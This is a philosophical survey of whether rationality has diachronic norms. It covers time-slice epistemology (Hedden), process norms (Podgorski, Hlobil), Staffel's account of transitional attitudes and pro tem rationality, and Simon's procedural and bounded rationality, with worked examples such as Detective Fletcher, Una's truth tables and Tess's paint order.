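Hedden discusses a similar case, in which a racial bias makes a man forget any evidence against a claim he wants to be true. Hedden accepts that once the bias has gone, neither the man nor his belief need be irrational, although the man is irrational for having the bias while it lasts. Hedden compares him to someone whose bias kept him away from the bookshops where he would have found the evidence. That person's belief can also be rational, provided he has no reason to suspect that his bias is having this effect.

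Hedden seems right about Marco's state on Friday, since Marco can hardly do better with only the praise to go on. His account still leaves out the loss of evidence. Hedden can criticise Marco's wish at each moment he has it, but Marco would have had the same wish in a week when no bad reviews came in and the wish destroyed no evidence. To say that Marco did worse in the week when he forgot the reviews, we have to judge something that happened between one state and the next.

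Forgetting evidence should perhaps not always change a person's mind. Schwarz observes that if evidence can ever support a claim without proving it, prior probabilities must be biased against situations in which the evidence misleads. Being a brain in a vat is the extreme example. Suppose a reliable source warns a woman on Monday that by Friday she will be living in a perfect simulation. By Friday she has forgotten the warning but still believes she is in a simulation. Her remaining evidence favours an ordinary life, so on Hedden's norm she should give up a true belief that she formed for an excellent reason. A norm on how beliefs change could let her keep it. This case shows why someone might want such norms, even though Shangri-La makes them look too rigid.

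Cassell (2025), in *Time-slice epistemology for Bayesians*, grants the motives for the time-slice view and asks whether Bayesians can have a version of it. Suppose that a claim E seems true to someone at noon and false a minute later. If she remembers what she learned at noon, her total evidence now contains both E and its negation. She cannot conditionalize on this evidence, because a contradiction has probability zero. Hedden's norm agrees with conditionalization, the rule it replaces, only when people remember what they have learned, and remembering more makes such conflicts more likely. People may forget enough to make the conflicts rare, but then the norm will also agree with conditionalization less often.

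Hedden has a possible reply, based on his example of a woman who sees a jellybean that looks red and then learns that she is colour-blind. In his view, the claim that the jellybean is red is then no longer part of her evidence. The earlier claim E could stop being evidence in the same way, which would remove the contradiction. But we would then need an account of when a claim stops being evidence, and which of two conflicting claims does so. Until there is one, the norm does not fix a credence in the cases Cassell describes.

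Cassell also examines a substitute for conditionalization that Christopher Meacham proposed in 2010, which replaces a person's earlier credences with her present opinions about what they were. Suppose that she has just learned E, and is 75% sure that her earlier credence in a claim given E was 0.8 and 25% sure that it was 0.4. Her credence in the claim should now be 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4, which is 0.7. Meacham's norm does not require a uniquely rational starting point. Cassell thinks that it resembles conditionalization too little to count as a replacement, and that Hedden's norm resembles conditionalization so closely that it shares some of the same defects. Cassell therefore proposes a third norm that borrows from both.

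Synchronic Conditionalization gives Priya no time to think, because it requires her credence about the meeting to match her total evidence at every moment, including the moment the evidence changes. Nora gets no time either, because P is coherent and so already assigns probability 1 to the correct digit of π.

### Podgorski's reply in *Mind*

Podgorski grants for the sake of argument that Hedden's Synchronicity is true, but denies that it rules out diachronic norms. He compares Hedden's reasoning with Zeno's paradox of the arrow. Zeno concluded that an arrow never moves because at any single instant it occupies one place and is not moving from it, but motion happens over an interval. Similarly, a person can break a police officer's order "Don't move!" only over an interval. Podgorski thinks that some norms of rationality work like this. Even if the attitudes a person should have at each moment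 depend on that moment alone, there could be further facts about whether she reasoned well between 9:00 and 9:05.

This is a good objection to the inference from Synchronicity as Hedden's paper defines it, but it does not refute the stronger claims that time-slice theorists also make. Moss's definition includes the claim that all fundamental facts are about single moments. In his book, as Lenman quotes it in *Reasons without Humans*, Hedden defines Synchronicity as the claim that "All requirements of rationality are synchronic". Podgorski's comparison shows that claims like these need their own argument.

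In one of Podgorski's cases against time-slice theorists, his friend Minnie normally breaks every promise, but she is superstitious and always keeps promises made on the thirteenth of the month. On the thirteenth she promises to come to his party. Podgorski knows all this, thinks it over and comes to believe that she will be there. At the moment he forms the belief, he forgets what day it is. The evidence he then has indicates that she will stay away, so a time-slice theorist has to say that he should believe she will. But to have arrived at that belief, he would have had to ignore the date while he still knew it.

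A time-slice theorist could answer that the belief is unsupported when it appears, although forming it was sensible. This seems right, and Podgorski allows that the thinker may then have to drop the belief. But the evidence the thinker has left at the end supports only the verdict that the belief is unsupported, not the verdict that forming it was sensible.

In another case, Anna gains some evidence, reasons from it and forms a belief. In a different world, Beth gains the same evidence and begins the same reasoning, but lightning strikes her halfway through and she forgets everything. Elsewhere in that world, lightning strikes Carla and puts her brain into exactly the state Anna's was in at the halfway point. Carla's thinking continues to the end and she forms the belief. The first half of Beth's history and the second half of Carla's together contain every momentary state that Anna went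 through, but only Anna formed a belief in response to evidence.

The example also shows why Podgorski prefers norms on processes to conditionalization. A well-timed series of lightning strikes could satisfy conditionalization, but a process has to be causally connected. In his view, this requirement also solves the problem of the duplicates in California. A norm on reasoning applies wherever one mental state leads to another in the right way, so we can apply it to Lefty without deciding who she is.

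### Hedden's answer that process norms are derivative

In a chapter of his 2015 book, *Doxastic Processes and Responsibility*, Hedden had already described reasoning as a self-help tool for thinkers with limited minds. He concludes that a theory of ideal rationality need not include norms for reasoning, because a perfectly rational being would already have the right attitudes and would not need to reason.

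In *Mental Processes and Synchronicity*, Hedden (2016) finds Podgorski's cases unconvincing but concedes that the general challenge might justify requirements on reasoning. These requirements would be derivative, in that a pattern of reasoning would count as rational only to the extent that it tends to lead people to satisfy the synchronic requirements better.

The idea that the process is only a means is less plausible for some attitudes than for others. Na'aman asks us to imagine a pill that takes a bereaved person straight from the news of the death to acceptance. If grieving were only a means of reaching acceptance, skipping it would be an improvement, and few people think it would be. An emotion can also come too soon, as when somebody laughs before a joke has had time to be funny. Na'aman admits that the idea is more plausible for beliefs. It is hard to say what Priya would lose if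 she could know at once that she would miss her meeting.

Hlobil (2015), in *There Are Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, thinks that something would be lost even there. His argument, with a boiler and a radiator added, starts from someone who believes three things:

- The radiator is cold.
- If the boiler is on, the radiator is warm.
- If the boiler is off, the radiator is cold.

She concludes that the boiler is off. She could validly infer this from her first two beliefs. Or she could infer it from the first and third, that the radiator is cold and that it is cold when the boiler is off. The second inference commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Someone who knows only that the streets are wet when it rains cannot conclude from wet streets that it has rained. Her beliefs before and after are the same in both cases, but she reasons badly in the second. Hlobil concludes that some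 norms apply to the inference itself.

Hedden could reply that the two conclusions rest on different grounds, so the resulting states differ. Hlobil answers by imagining a demon that gives a third person the same beliefs on the same bad grounds, without any reasoning. Her final state has every fault that the fallacious reasoner's has, but she has not committed a fallacy. Blaming a disposition to argue fallaciously does not help either, because a person can have that disposition and still reason validly on this occasion.

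That is a strong case that norms on reasoning exist, but Hlobil's arguments that they are not derivative are less decisive. He imagines a brain implant that stops a person from reasoning and gives her beliefs by the most reliable method for meeting the synchronic norms. He thinks she would be missing something good. Perhaps she would, but people can miss something good without being less rational. He also points out that affirming the consequent would still be a fallacy in a world where the converse of every true conditional was also true. The fallacy would never lead from truth to falsehood in that world, so its unreliability cannot be what is wrong with it. This is an objection to judging reasoning by how often it reaches the truth. But Hedden judges reasoning by whether it tends to produce beliefs that the evidence supports, and people's evidence in that world might still give no support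 to the converse.

### A reasoner who never reaches the better state

Hedden's answer works best when the thinker can reach the better state. Priya's thinking is good because it brings her in five minutes to the belief that her evidence supports. But suppose Nora has an hour, and no method she could run in that time would determine the 87,653rd digit. She can calculate until two candidates are left, or pick her favourite number and be certain of it.

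If good reasoning is whatever tends to bring a person into full compliance with the ideal, Nora should pick her favourite number. Over many positions, picking it would give her the omniscient reasoner's credences about one time in ten, whereas an hour of calculation that always leaves two candidates never would. Hedden cannot mean this, and he writes of satisfying the requirements "better", which suggests that compliance comes in degrees.

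We can make this precise with a measure of distance. For each of the ten digits, take the difference between Nora's credence and the omniscient reasoner's, square it, and add up the results:

| What Nora does | Her credences | Distance from the ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 in each digit | 0.9 |
| Calculates for an hour | 0.5 in each of two digits | 0.5 |
| Picks her favourite number | 1 in one digit | 0 if right, 2 if wrong, about 1.8 on average |

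The ranking is now the sensible one, even though it comes from an unreachable ideal. So Nora's inability to be omniscient does not by itself refute the claim that norms on her reasoning are derivative.

But the ideal adds very little here. The omniscient reasoner gives credence 1 to the true digit and 0 to the others, so on this question the distance from perfect rationality is the distance from the truth. In a research statement on the National University of Singapore's page *Assistant Professor Abelard Bruno Podgorski*, Podgorski raises this worry, that ideals of rationality have no useful role distinct from that of purely objective ideals like truth. Hedden can distinguish the two in ordinary empirical cases, because evidence can support a falsehood, but not in mathematics as long as P has to be coherent. The derivation then shows that Nora's reasoning is good because it tends to bring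 her closer to the truth, which can be said without appealing to synchronic norms.

The advice about the favourite number also depends on the measure, since full compliance and squared distance give opposite results. Synchronic Conditionalization does not include a rule for choosing between them. It is also unclear what Nora could learn from the ideal reasoner's habits. Hlobil notes that a thinker who always satisfied the synchronic norms would never need to deduce anything, so she might have no disposition to reason deductively that others could imitate. Such a thinker would write the digit down at once, but Nora would be guessing if she did the same.

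A derivative norm can still be binding. Speed limits exist for the sake of safety, and a driver who ignores them is at fault even if she has never thought about why they exist. Hedden may be right that we value good reasoning for the states it leads to. Even then, norms on reasoning would be the only ones Nora can follow during her hour, and their content would depend on what she can compute in that time, which can't be worked out from the ideal reasoner's credences.

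## A detective midway through her evidence: Staffel's account of unfinished reasoning

After an hour of calculation, Nora had credence 0.5 in each of two digits. One way to show that this was better than guessing is to measure how far her credences were from the truth. A more direct way is to ask whether they fitted the reasoning she had done by then, and Staffel has built a theory of rationality around that question.

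In the main example of Staffel's *Credences and Suspended Judgments as Transitional Attitudes*, Manny has committed a murder and planted evidence against Fred. Detective Fletcher looks over the evidence and becomes 90% confident that Fred did it, as Manny hoped. When she examines it more carefully, she notices details that don't fit together. She works out that someone has framed Fred, and her credence in his guilt falls to 2%. She receives no new information about the crime between the first credence and the second. Staffel stipulates that Fletcher reasons well throughout and that the evidence supports her final credence.

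Another example concerns Una, a beginner in logic who has to say which formulas on a list are tautologies. The first formula is one, but she can't tell by looking at it, so she starts with a credence of 50%. She writes out the truth table and finds that the formula is true in every row. Her credence rises only to 80%, because she doesn't fully trust her work. She then constructs a proof by a different method and becomes nearly certain. In a variant, the test ends before she can finish the proof, and she answers "tautology" with a credence of 80%.

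Fletcher's 90% credence about Fred was badly wrong. Una's credences of 50% and 80% were incoherent, since a tautology should have credence 1. Yet it is hard to say what either should have thought instead at the time.

### Transitional and terminal attitudes

An inquiry consists of collecting information and deliberating about what it shows. Staffel calls a person's attitude to a possible answer transitional if she holds it at the start of her deliberation or during it, and terminal if she forms it as the conclusion. Fletcher's 90% and Una's 50% and 80% are transitional, while Fletcher's 2% and Una's near certainty are terminal.

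A terminal attitude does not have to settle the question. In another version of the story, Fletcher thinks her evidence through, ends up 50% confident that Fred was framed, and realises that something at the murder scene would decide the matter. Her 50% confidence is terminal because she has got all she can from her current evidence, even though she is about to look for more. A person can also finish reasoning about one question while still working on another. Fletcher notices that the Camel cigarette ends at the scene have filters, whereas she has only seen Fred smoke filterless Camels. She concludes that someone else dropped them, but she has not yet made up her mind about the murder.

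People tend to keep a terminal attitude until they get new information or start to doubt their reasoning, while a transitional one may change with the next thought. They are also more willing to speak and act on a terminal attitude. If a reporter asked Fletcher early on whether Fred was the killer, she would probably say that she couldn't tell yet. As in an example from Staffel's *Transitional Attitudes and the Unmooring View of Higher-Order Evidence*, she might still make sure that he had no chance to destroy evidence, because that would be useful if he was guilty and do little harm if he wasn't. Una acts on a transitional credence only because the test is ending. People also revise their other opinions to fit a terminal attitude, but keep a transitional one largely separate. While Fletcher is at 90%, she has little reason to rethink everything she believes about Fred's friends, because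 she may have to undo the changes within the hour.

These are only tendencies, since a careful credence near the end of a deliberation can be steadier than a conclusion somebody has jumped to. Staffel also thinks that transitional and terminal credences are the same kind of attitude in different roles. If someone finishes deliberating with a credence of 0.7, then suspects a mistake and starts again, she still has the same credence, but it is now transitional. Staffel uses this point to explain how people should react to evidence of their own errors. On her view, such evidence turns a conclusion back into a transitional attitude until they have checked their reasoning.

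### Why the usual notions of justification misjudge Fletcher

Epistemologists commonly distinguish two ways an attitude can be justified. A credence is propositionally justified for a person if her total evidence supports it, whether or not she has it. It is doxastically justified if she has it and bases it properly on the evidence that supports it. A credence that her total evidence doesn't support is therefore not justified in either sense.

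Fletcher has the same evidence throughout, and it supports a credence of 2%. Her early credence of 90% lacks both kinds of justification, as does the verdict of a lazy detective who closes the case on first impressions. Bayesian norms do no better, since neither coherence nor conditionalization takes account of how far someone has got with her thinking, and so they require Una to be certain before she starts reasoning.

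One possible repair is to count only the evidence that Fletcher has considered so far. Staffel rejects it because Fletcher may have considered all of her evidence by the time she reaches 90%. She may have read every page of the file without seeing that a detail on one page conflicts with a detail on another. Una's truth table likewise contains everything she needs to be certain. A standard for unfinished reasoning has to depend on how thoroughly a person has thought about her evidence as well as how much of it she has looked at.

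Some philosophers make justification depend on a person's abilities, so that evidence supports a claim for her only if she can see the connection. This might help with Nora's case, since she couldn't work out her digit in an hour, but not with Fletcher's, since she can, and soon will, see that someone has framed Fred.

### Three conditions for a rational transitional attitude

Staffel (2021), in *Pro tem rationality*, proposes a separate standard for transitional attitudes. "Pro tem" means "for the time being". A person's transitional attitude at a given time is pro tem rational if it meets three conditions:

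1. She is using a permissible cognitive process to settle the question.
2. The attitude is suitably attuned to the evidence she has considered so far and to the way she has considered it.
3. She bases the attitude properly on that evidence and on that way of considering it.

Fletcher's 90% credence meets the conditions. She is thinking carefully about relevant evidence, a superficial reading of that evidence points to Fred, and she suspects him because of this reading.

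A detective who consulted only horoscopes would fail the first condition, even if her credences fitted them perfectly, because horoscopes are a hopeless way to find a murderer. One who read the file sensibly but became completely certain on that first reading would fail the second. One whose 90% credence fitted the file but came from a dislike of Fred would fail the third. In *Suspension in Inquiry*, Staffel treats the first two conditions as the propositional version of pro tem rationality and all three together as the doxastic version, so the old distinction between propositional and doxastic rationality also applies to pro tem rationality.

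Staffel also describes a Fletcher who reasons by counterinduction, which means judging what the evidence seems to support and then inferring the opposite. On first reading, this Fletcher too sees that the evidence seems to incriminate Fred. She therefore adopts a credence of 2%, which is exactly what the evidence supports. But counterinduction is a bad way to interpret evidence at any stage, and 2% doesn't fit anything she has noticed so far. The usual notions of justification rank this credence above the original Fletcher's 90%:

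| Credence in Fred's guilt | Propositionally justified | Doxastically justified | Pro tem rational |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on first reading | no | no | yes |
| 2% on first reading, by counterinduction | yes | no | no |
| 2% after full examination | yes | yes | no longer transitional |

Nora was certain that her digit was a 7 because she liked the number, and her certainty had the same fault as the credence in the second row. The example is convincing about which Fletcher reasons better, but it gives less support to the second condition in particular, because the counterinductive Fletcher also fails the first.

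The phrase "suitably attuned" also doesn't specify how confident a reasoner should be. Palmira, in *Provisional attitudes*, illustrates the view with Sarah, who is adding up a large restaurant bill. She gets €357.77 in her head and is 35% confident in the answer. She becomes 60% confident after getting the same result on paper, course by course, and 80% confident after using a pocket calculator. Her confidence clearly ought to rise at each step, but the three conditions don't explain why she should be 35% confident after the mental sum rather than 55%. Sarah could get a figure from her track record if she knew how often her mental sums are right. Attunement would then depend partly on how well her method performs over many bills.

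### What the account judges

Staffel's account is a hybrid of a norm on states and a norm on processes. It assesses an attitude that someone has at a time, as a norm on states does, but its first condition concerns the process she is using and its third concerns how she came to have the attitude. Two detectives could therefore both be 90% confident on the same evidence, and one of them could be irrational because she was reading horoscopes.

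The second condition depends on what the person has considered so far. Time-slice theorists such as Moss could accept it only if her present mental state reflects all the relevant facts about her past reasoning. Usually it does, as when Fletcher remembers what she has checked. But if Una forgot halfway through her proof that she had ever written a truth table, a credence of 80% would still fit what she had considered but not what she could remember. Whether she may keep that credence is an instance of the familiar problem of forgotten evidence.

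Staffel's account can also apply to Karl, who looked at the cakes while Priya worked out that she would miss her meeting. Podgorski's norm did not apply to him, because he wasn't considering the question. If Karl regards it as open whether he will be on time, his opinion about it is transitional, and it fails the first condition because he is not using any process to settle the question.

That seems the right verdict on Karl, but the condition rules out other cases too. Staffel counts her own credence that 997 is the largest prime below 1,000 as transitional, although she has no interest in finding out. If she isn't using any process to settle the question, her credence can't be pro tem rational, which seems harsh. The condition could allow for breaks. In one case in *Suspension in Inquiry*, the evidence in Fletcher's file already points to the gardener, and she could work this out in a couple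 of hours. But she expects a DNA result the next day and decides to leave the thinking until then. Staffel counts Fletcher's uncertainty in the meantime as pro tem rational. If the condition allows breaks, though, Karl can say that he is taking one.

Much therefore depends on what makes a process permissible. Relying on horoscopes is not permissible, and Staffel adds that the process must leave room for correcting mistakes. *Unfinished Business* (Staffel 2025), a book on the attitudes people hold in the middle of reasoning, devotes a chapter to each of the first two conditions.

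The question is difficult because a truth table is certain to give Una the right answer if she makes no slips, yet the same method would be useless for a formula built from 300 independent sentences. If an eventual right answer were enough, she could work all her life on a tiny fraction of the rows and still be using a permissible process. More plausibly, a permissible process must have a decent chance of answering the reasoner's question in the time available. Whether it does depends on how the method performs over a range of problems, so the first condition would then contain an algorithm norm.

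Hedden might take this as support for his claim that good reasoning is only a means to good conclusions. Even if he is right about the first condition, the second is harder to derive this way, because Fletcher can know that a method usually leads to good conclusions and still not know what to think when she is halfway through.

### Beliefs and other provisional attitudes

Staffel originally held that suspended judgements, like credences, can be transitional, but that outright beliefs cannot. She followed Jane Friedman, who holds that believing an answer means treating the question as settled, so that it is incoherent to believe the answer and keep inquiring.

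Staffel returned to the matter in 2025 in a paper listed on PhilPeople as *Are there transitional beliefs? – I think so?*. It asks whether a person can believe an answer to a question before she has finished deliberating about it. The title points to a reason for saying yes, since people say "I think so" about questions they are still working on. If that phrase reports a belief, Fletcher can believe that Fred did it while she is still going through the file. Friedman could reply that the phrase reports only a leaning.

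The three conditions apply to attitudes in general, so they can cover beliefs too. Jack, for example, believed that the shop was open while he was working out that it was closed. If that belief was transitional, his critics should ask whether it fitted the reasoning he had done so far, and its clash with his other beliefs would matter less.

Palmira traces the idea of a provisional judgement to Kant's lectures on logic and compares transitional attitudes with several others that philosophers have recently described. Zach Barnett's "inclinations" are opinions that a person forms by adding something to her evidence or setting some of it aside. For example, a juror who has heard damning testimony might judge the defendant innocent, supposing that the testimony is inadmissible. Will Fleisher's "endorsement" is the commitment of a researcher who defends a theory and builds her work on it without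 yet believing it. Palmira adds "hypothesis", the attitude of someone who favours one answer and directs her inquiry towards establishing it.

A hypothesis can stay fixed while transitional credences change. Fletcher might adopt the hypothesis that the gardener did it and spend the day checking his movements, while her credence in his guilt goes from 40% to 70% and back to 50%. On Palmira's view, Fletcher's hypothesis could be rational even if her evidence didn't support it, provided adopting it was the best way to make progress. Her credence, however, has to fit the evidence as far as she has understood it.

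### Does reasoning produce new evidence?

*Unfinished Business* is recent. Staffel's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026) lists a session on it at that year's Central Division meeting of the American Philosophical Association, but no published reviews. Many of the objections to the theory so far come from referees and Staffel's own papers.

One objection is that Fletcher's evidence changes, because she may gain new evidence when she spots a conflict between two pages of the file. Her initial evidence would then have justified 90%, and her final evidence would justify 2%. The ordinary notions of justification could cover both, so we wouldn't need a special standard.

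Staffel replies that this misdescribes what happens. Fletcher would naturally say that she first thought the evidence pointed to Fred and then realised that it didn't. On the objector's view she would be wrong, because the evidence did point to Fred until she thought harder. The view also implies that a file nobody had thought about yet would hardly support any answer.

Staffel later added a regress argument against the objection. It starts from three claims that the objector seems to need:

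- What a person is justified in believing depends on her total evidence.
- To be justified in believing something, she must see that her evidence supports it.
- Whenever she sees that her evidence supports something, this insight becomes part of her evidence.

Suppose Fletcher sees that the file supports Fred's innocence. By the third claim, her evidence now consists of the file and this insight. By the first two, she must also see that the file and the insight together support his innocence. This second insight enlarges her evidence again, so there is always a further insight she must have.

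The objector could give up the third claim for easy steps. Brian Weatherson, for instance, thinks that people need extra evidence only for inferences that aren't obvious. Staffel answers that Fletcher's case may not involve a difficult inference. Fletcher may only need to think of two facts at the same moment, after which the answer is obvious.

This is a good answer for Fletcher but a weaker one for Una. Her completed truth table is a sheet of paper she had never seen before, with a column of Ts on it. It is natural to call it new evidence, and Staffel accepts that reasoning sometimes produces new evidence. But this evidence can't make Una's 80% credence coherent, because a coherent credal state gives a tautology probability 1 conditional on any evidence with a probability above zero. Anyone who thinks her 80% is rational has to relax coherence somewhere.

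### Learning logic

In the chapter "Bayesian Double Standards" of *Unfinished Business*, Staffel discusses how to model logical learning formally. Logical learning is what Una does when she discovers that her formula is a tautology, and what Einstein did when he derived the peculiarity in Mercury's orbit. The standard Bayesian theory does not allow for it.

A Bayesian who distinguishes transitional from terminal attitudes can apply a different standard to each. Coherence with the probability axioms can remain the standard for conclusions, and Una's near certainty comes close to meeting it. Her earlier credences need only be pro tem rational, so she is not at fault for taking time to reach the answer. Staffel notes that one could also combine pro tem rationality with a more lenient standard for conclusions.

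It might seem that a Bayesian could manage with one standard by describing Una's progress as ordinary updating. Suppose that her truth tables correctly identify 80% of tautologies and wrongly pass 20% of other formulas. She starts at 0.5. Once the table has come out true in every row, Bayes's theorem gives

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

Suppose also that she finds a proof for 90% of tautologies and mistakenly thinks she has found one for 1% of other formulas. A proof then takes her from 0.8 to

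(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.01) = 0.72 / 0.722,

which is just over 0.997. With these invented error rates, the model reproduces Una's credences almost exactly. But the calculation starts from a credence of 0.5 in a tautology, which no coherent credal state contains. It takes its updating rule from a theory that forbids its starting point.

Glauber De Bona and Staffel have worked on this gap in papers whose abstracts appear on PhilPeople. In one, they note that conditionalization isn't defined for people whose credences are already incoherent, and they extend a betting argument for conditionalization to cover such people's plans for updating. In another, they observe that the standard arguments for conditionalization assume a person who makes no logical errors, and they defend a more general rule for people who can learn about logic.

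Rules like these specify how Una's credence should change when the table comes out true, but they don't by themselves explain why 0.5 was a sensible starting point. Pro tem rationality can explain why. She had only read the formula, and nothing she had noticed favoured either answer.

### Could one standard be enough?

Someone might accept all of this and still doubt that we need two standards of rationality. We could judge every credence by how well it fits the person's understanding of her evidence at the time, and Fletcher's credences of 90% and 2% would both meet that single standard.

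Staffel objects that such a standard can't explain why Fletcher should act on her 2% and not on her 90%. A referee suggested explaining this by saying that Fletcher should act on her credence about Fred only if she is confident that it represents her evidence well.

Staffel replies with a dilemma. If Fletcher is confident that 90% is the right response to her evidence, she has no reason to hold back or to go on thinking. If she thinks it is probably the wrong response, she has a credence that she herself regards as unsupported, which philosophers call epistemic akrasia and usually count as irrational. With two standards, Fletcher can think that 90% fits her reasoning so far and that she will probably end up with a different credence.

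Fletcher might escape by being unsure whether 90% is right, but Una can't, because she knows that logic settles whether the formula is a tautology. She therefore knows that her evidence supports a credence of either 1 or 0, not 0.8. Staffel makes the same point about a woman working out her share of a lunch bill.

The first half of the dilemma is less secure. People also hold back from acting on credences they regard as fully supported. If Fletcher's evidence really is inconclusive and the DNA result is due tomorrow, her uncertainty is the right response to her evidence, but she would be foolish to arrest anyone tonight. At 90%, she might hold back simply because another hour of thought would take little effort and could change her mind. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that taking account of more evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision, provided that doing so uses no time or other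 resources. Staffel cites the theorem to explain why people prefer to act on terminal attitudes, but that explanation works equally well if there is only one standard.

A defender of the single standard can also answer the charge of akrasia. Una's credence of 80% is the right response to her evidence as far as she has processed it. This doesn't conflict with her claim that her evidence supports a credence of 1 or 0, because that claim is about the evidence fully processed.

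This standard gives no grounds for criticizing people who stop reasoning too early. Staffel describes a Detective Tupper, who jumps to a conclusion from part of his evidence although he has further evidence that undermines it. His belief may fit everything he has considered so far, but he shouldn't have concluded anything yet. A defender of a single standard therefore has to add a norm on when to stop reasoning. Staffel's own proposal is fairly close to a single standard with such a norm added, though she calls it "highly revisionary".

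### When to stop

On Staffel's account, a person's attitude is transitional if she considers her deliberation unfinished. Staffel compares Una with a less careful student who writes out a truth table and doesn't check it. Suppose that he also has a credence of 80%. Unlike Una's, his credence is a conclusion. If conclusions have to match what the evidence supports, his 80% is irrational and hers is rational, although they have done the same work. He could apparently make his credence rational by deciding to look again tomorrow.

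One reply is that the student's credence is fine but he stopped too soon. This criticizes how he reasoned, so it relies on a process norm. It correctly identifies the difference between the students, but it can't be the whole answer. Nora may have had good reason to stop after her fast program made her 98% confident in a 3, but her conclusion was still incoherent. Defending her requires the more lenient standard for conclusions, on which a suitable rule of thumb can produce a rational conclusion. Staffel leaves room for this standard without adopting it.

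*Humble Reasoning*, a paper by Staffel, argues that one natural view of intellectually humble deliberation leads to an infinite regress, according to its abstract on PhilPeople. On this view, a humble person should always adjust her confidence to allow for the chance that she has made a mistake. Suppose that Una's proof would make her certain if she trusted it completely, but she thinks there is a 4% chance that it contains an error, in which case she would return to 50% confidence. Allowing for this gives her a confidence of 0.96 × 1 + 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.98. But she may also have made a mistake in working out this adjustment. If she has to allow for every such possibility, she can never finish reasoning.

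The later adjustments will usually be tiny, so the regress needn't leave Una wondering whether the formula is a tautology. But she never reaches a conclusion that takes account of everything the view tells her to consider. One could keep the view as an ideal and let people stop once further adjustments aren't worth the effort. Una's conclusion would then be good enough for practical purposes but never fully justified.

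Staffel prefers to drop the demand for endless adjustment. A person may conclude only when she can reasonably think that her reasoning meets a suitable benchmark of quality, and she may then ignore the small remaining chance of error. The benchmark can vary with what is at stake and how hard the problem is. The psychologist Rakefet Ackerman has proposed that people do something similar in practice, by starting with a target level of confidence and lowering it, or giving up, if they can't reach it.

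Fletcher's evidence about the murder cannot determine this benchmark. With a few details in the file still unexplained, she might be right to stop reasoning at 2% if another case is more urgent, but not if Fred is about to stand trial.

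## A shortcut that is worth taking though it leaves an error

In a simple invented case, we can calculate exactly when someone should stop thinking. Tess has to order paint for a hall. The plan in front of her has all the measurements she needs to calculate the right amount, but her first estimate is 16 litres off. Each further step of calculation halves the error and takes $1.50 worth of her time. Each litre too many or too few costs her $1.

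| Steps | Error left | Cost of error | Cost of thinking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 litres | $16.00 | $0.00 | $16.00 |
| 1 | 8 litres | $8.00 | $1.50 | $9.50 |
| 2 | 4 litres | $4.00 | $3.00 | $7.00 |
| 3 | 2 litres | $2.00 | $4.50 | $6.50 |
| 4 | 1 litre | $1.00 | $6.00 | $7.00 |

She should stop after three steps, because a fourth would save $1 on paint and cost $1.50 in time. She knows her order will then be 2 litres off, but she can't correct it because she doesn't know whether she has ordered too much or too little. The best stopping point depends on the prices. If each litre of error cost $4, she should take five steps, and if each step cost $3, only two.

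Tess's credences are bad, because a coherent reasoner with the same plan would be certain of the right amount. But she follows the best procedure she can, since stopping at any other point would have left her worse off.

### Procedural rationality

Herbert Simon gave these two kinds of assessment their usual names. In *From Substantive to Procedural Rationality*, Simon (1976) calls behaviour substantively rational if it is the right way to achieve a person's goals in her situation. An economist can work out what behaviour that is without knowing how people think, so Simon observed that economists who assumed people always behaved this way had no reason to read psychology. Behaviour is procedurally rational if it is "the outcome of appropriate deliberation". Tess's order is procedurally rational, although a better order was available. If she had guessed the exact amount by luck, her order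 would have been substantively but not procedurally rational.

Simon's best-known procedure for limited minds is satisficing. A person decides in advance what is good enough, looks at her options one at a time and takes the first that qualifies. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, imagines someone who books a conference hotel this way. She wants three stars, a continental breakfast, a price under $150 and a location within five miles. She passes over an excellent $100 room because it is six miles away, and books a barely satisfactory one at the top of her price range.

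Thorstad gives three reasons why a shortcut of this kind, or heuristic, can still be a rational way to decide. The effort it saves may outweigh the loss in quality. The more thorough method may be beyond the person's abilities, and she isn't rationally required to do what she can't. A simple rule also sometimes gives better answers than a complicated one, even when thinking takes no effort. For example, a formula with many adjustable terms, fitted to ten house sales, will partly reflect chance features of those sales, which statisticians call overfitting, so it may predict the eleventh badly.

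One bad booking is weak evidence against satisficing. Thorstad (2023), in *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, points out that success in a single case is largely luck, and that a fair test looks at how a method performs across an environment of similar problems. This test is effectively an algorithm norm, though Thorstad doesn't call it one. The best-known heuristics all do well in some environments and badly in others, so it makes little sense to ask whether a heuristic is rational without naming the environment.

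### Bounded optimality and resource-rational analysis

Computer scientists have given an exact version of it. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, start from a machine M, a class of environments E and a measure U of how well the machine does. Each program l that the machine can run then has an expected value V(l, M, E, U). A program l* is bounded optimal if

V(l*, M, E, U) ≥ V(l, M, E, U) for every program l that M can run.

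Perfect rationality would require M to take the best action at every moment, which may be impossible with any program M has. Bounded optimality requires only that M run the best of those programs.

The best program overall may not be the best for any particular problem. Suppose half of Tess's jobs start 16 litres off and half start 64 litres off, and she can't tell which is which. Three steps would be best for the easier jobs and five for the harder ones. But if she has to take the same number of steps every time, four is best, with an average cost of $8.50, compared with $9.50 for three and $8.75 for five.

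Strict bounded optimality is also fragile, since a small change in the machine can change which program is best. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a weaker property, asymptotic bounded optimality. Roughly, a program has this property if, given a machine faster by some fixed factor, it would do at least as well on all sufficiently hard problems as any rival on the original machine. Computer scientists similarly ignore constant factors in running time when they compare algorithms.

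Cognitive scientists use the same idea to explain how people think. In resource-rational analysis, which Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths developed, a researcher specifies the problem a person faces, the mental operations she can use, and the time and effort each one takes. The researcher then derives the procedure that best balances accuracy against time and effort, and checks whether people's behavior matches it.

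The philosopher Thomas Icard and others have explored the proposal that people judge by calling a few cases to mind instead of weighing everything they know. This might be sensible. Suppose one horse beats another 90% of the time, and a bettor can picture the race with the right frequencies but can't state them. If she pictures it once and backs the winner, she will be right 82% of the time. Picturing it three times and going with the majority raises this to about 88%, and no amount of further thought could raise it past 90%.

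If researchers choose the operations and the resources each one requires after seeing what people do, they can make almost any behaviour look optimal. The approach is more informative when it predicts how behaviour will change as those requirements change.

### Anchoring

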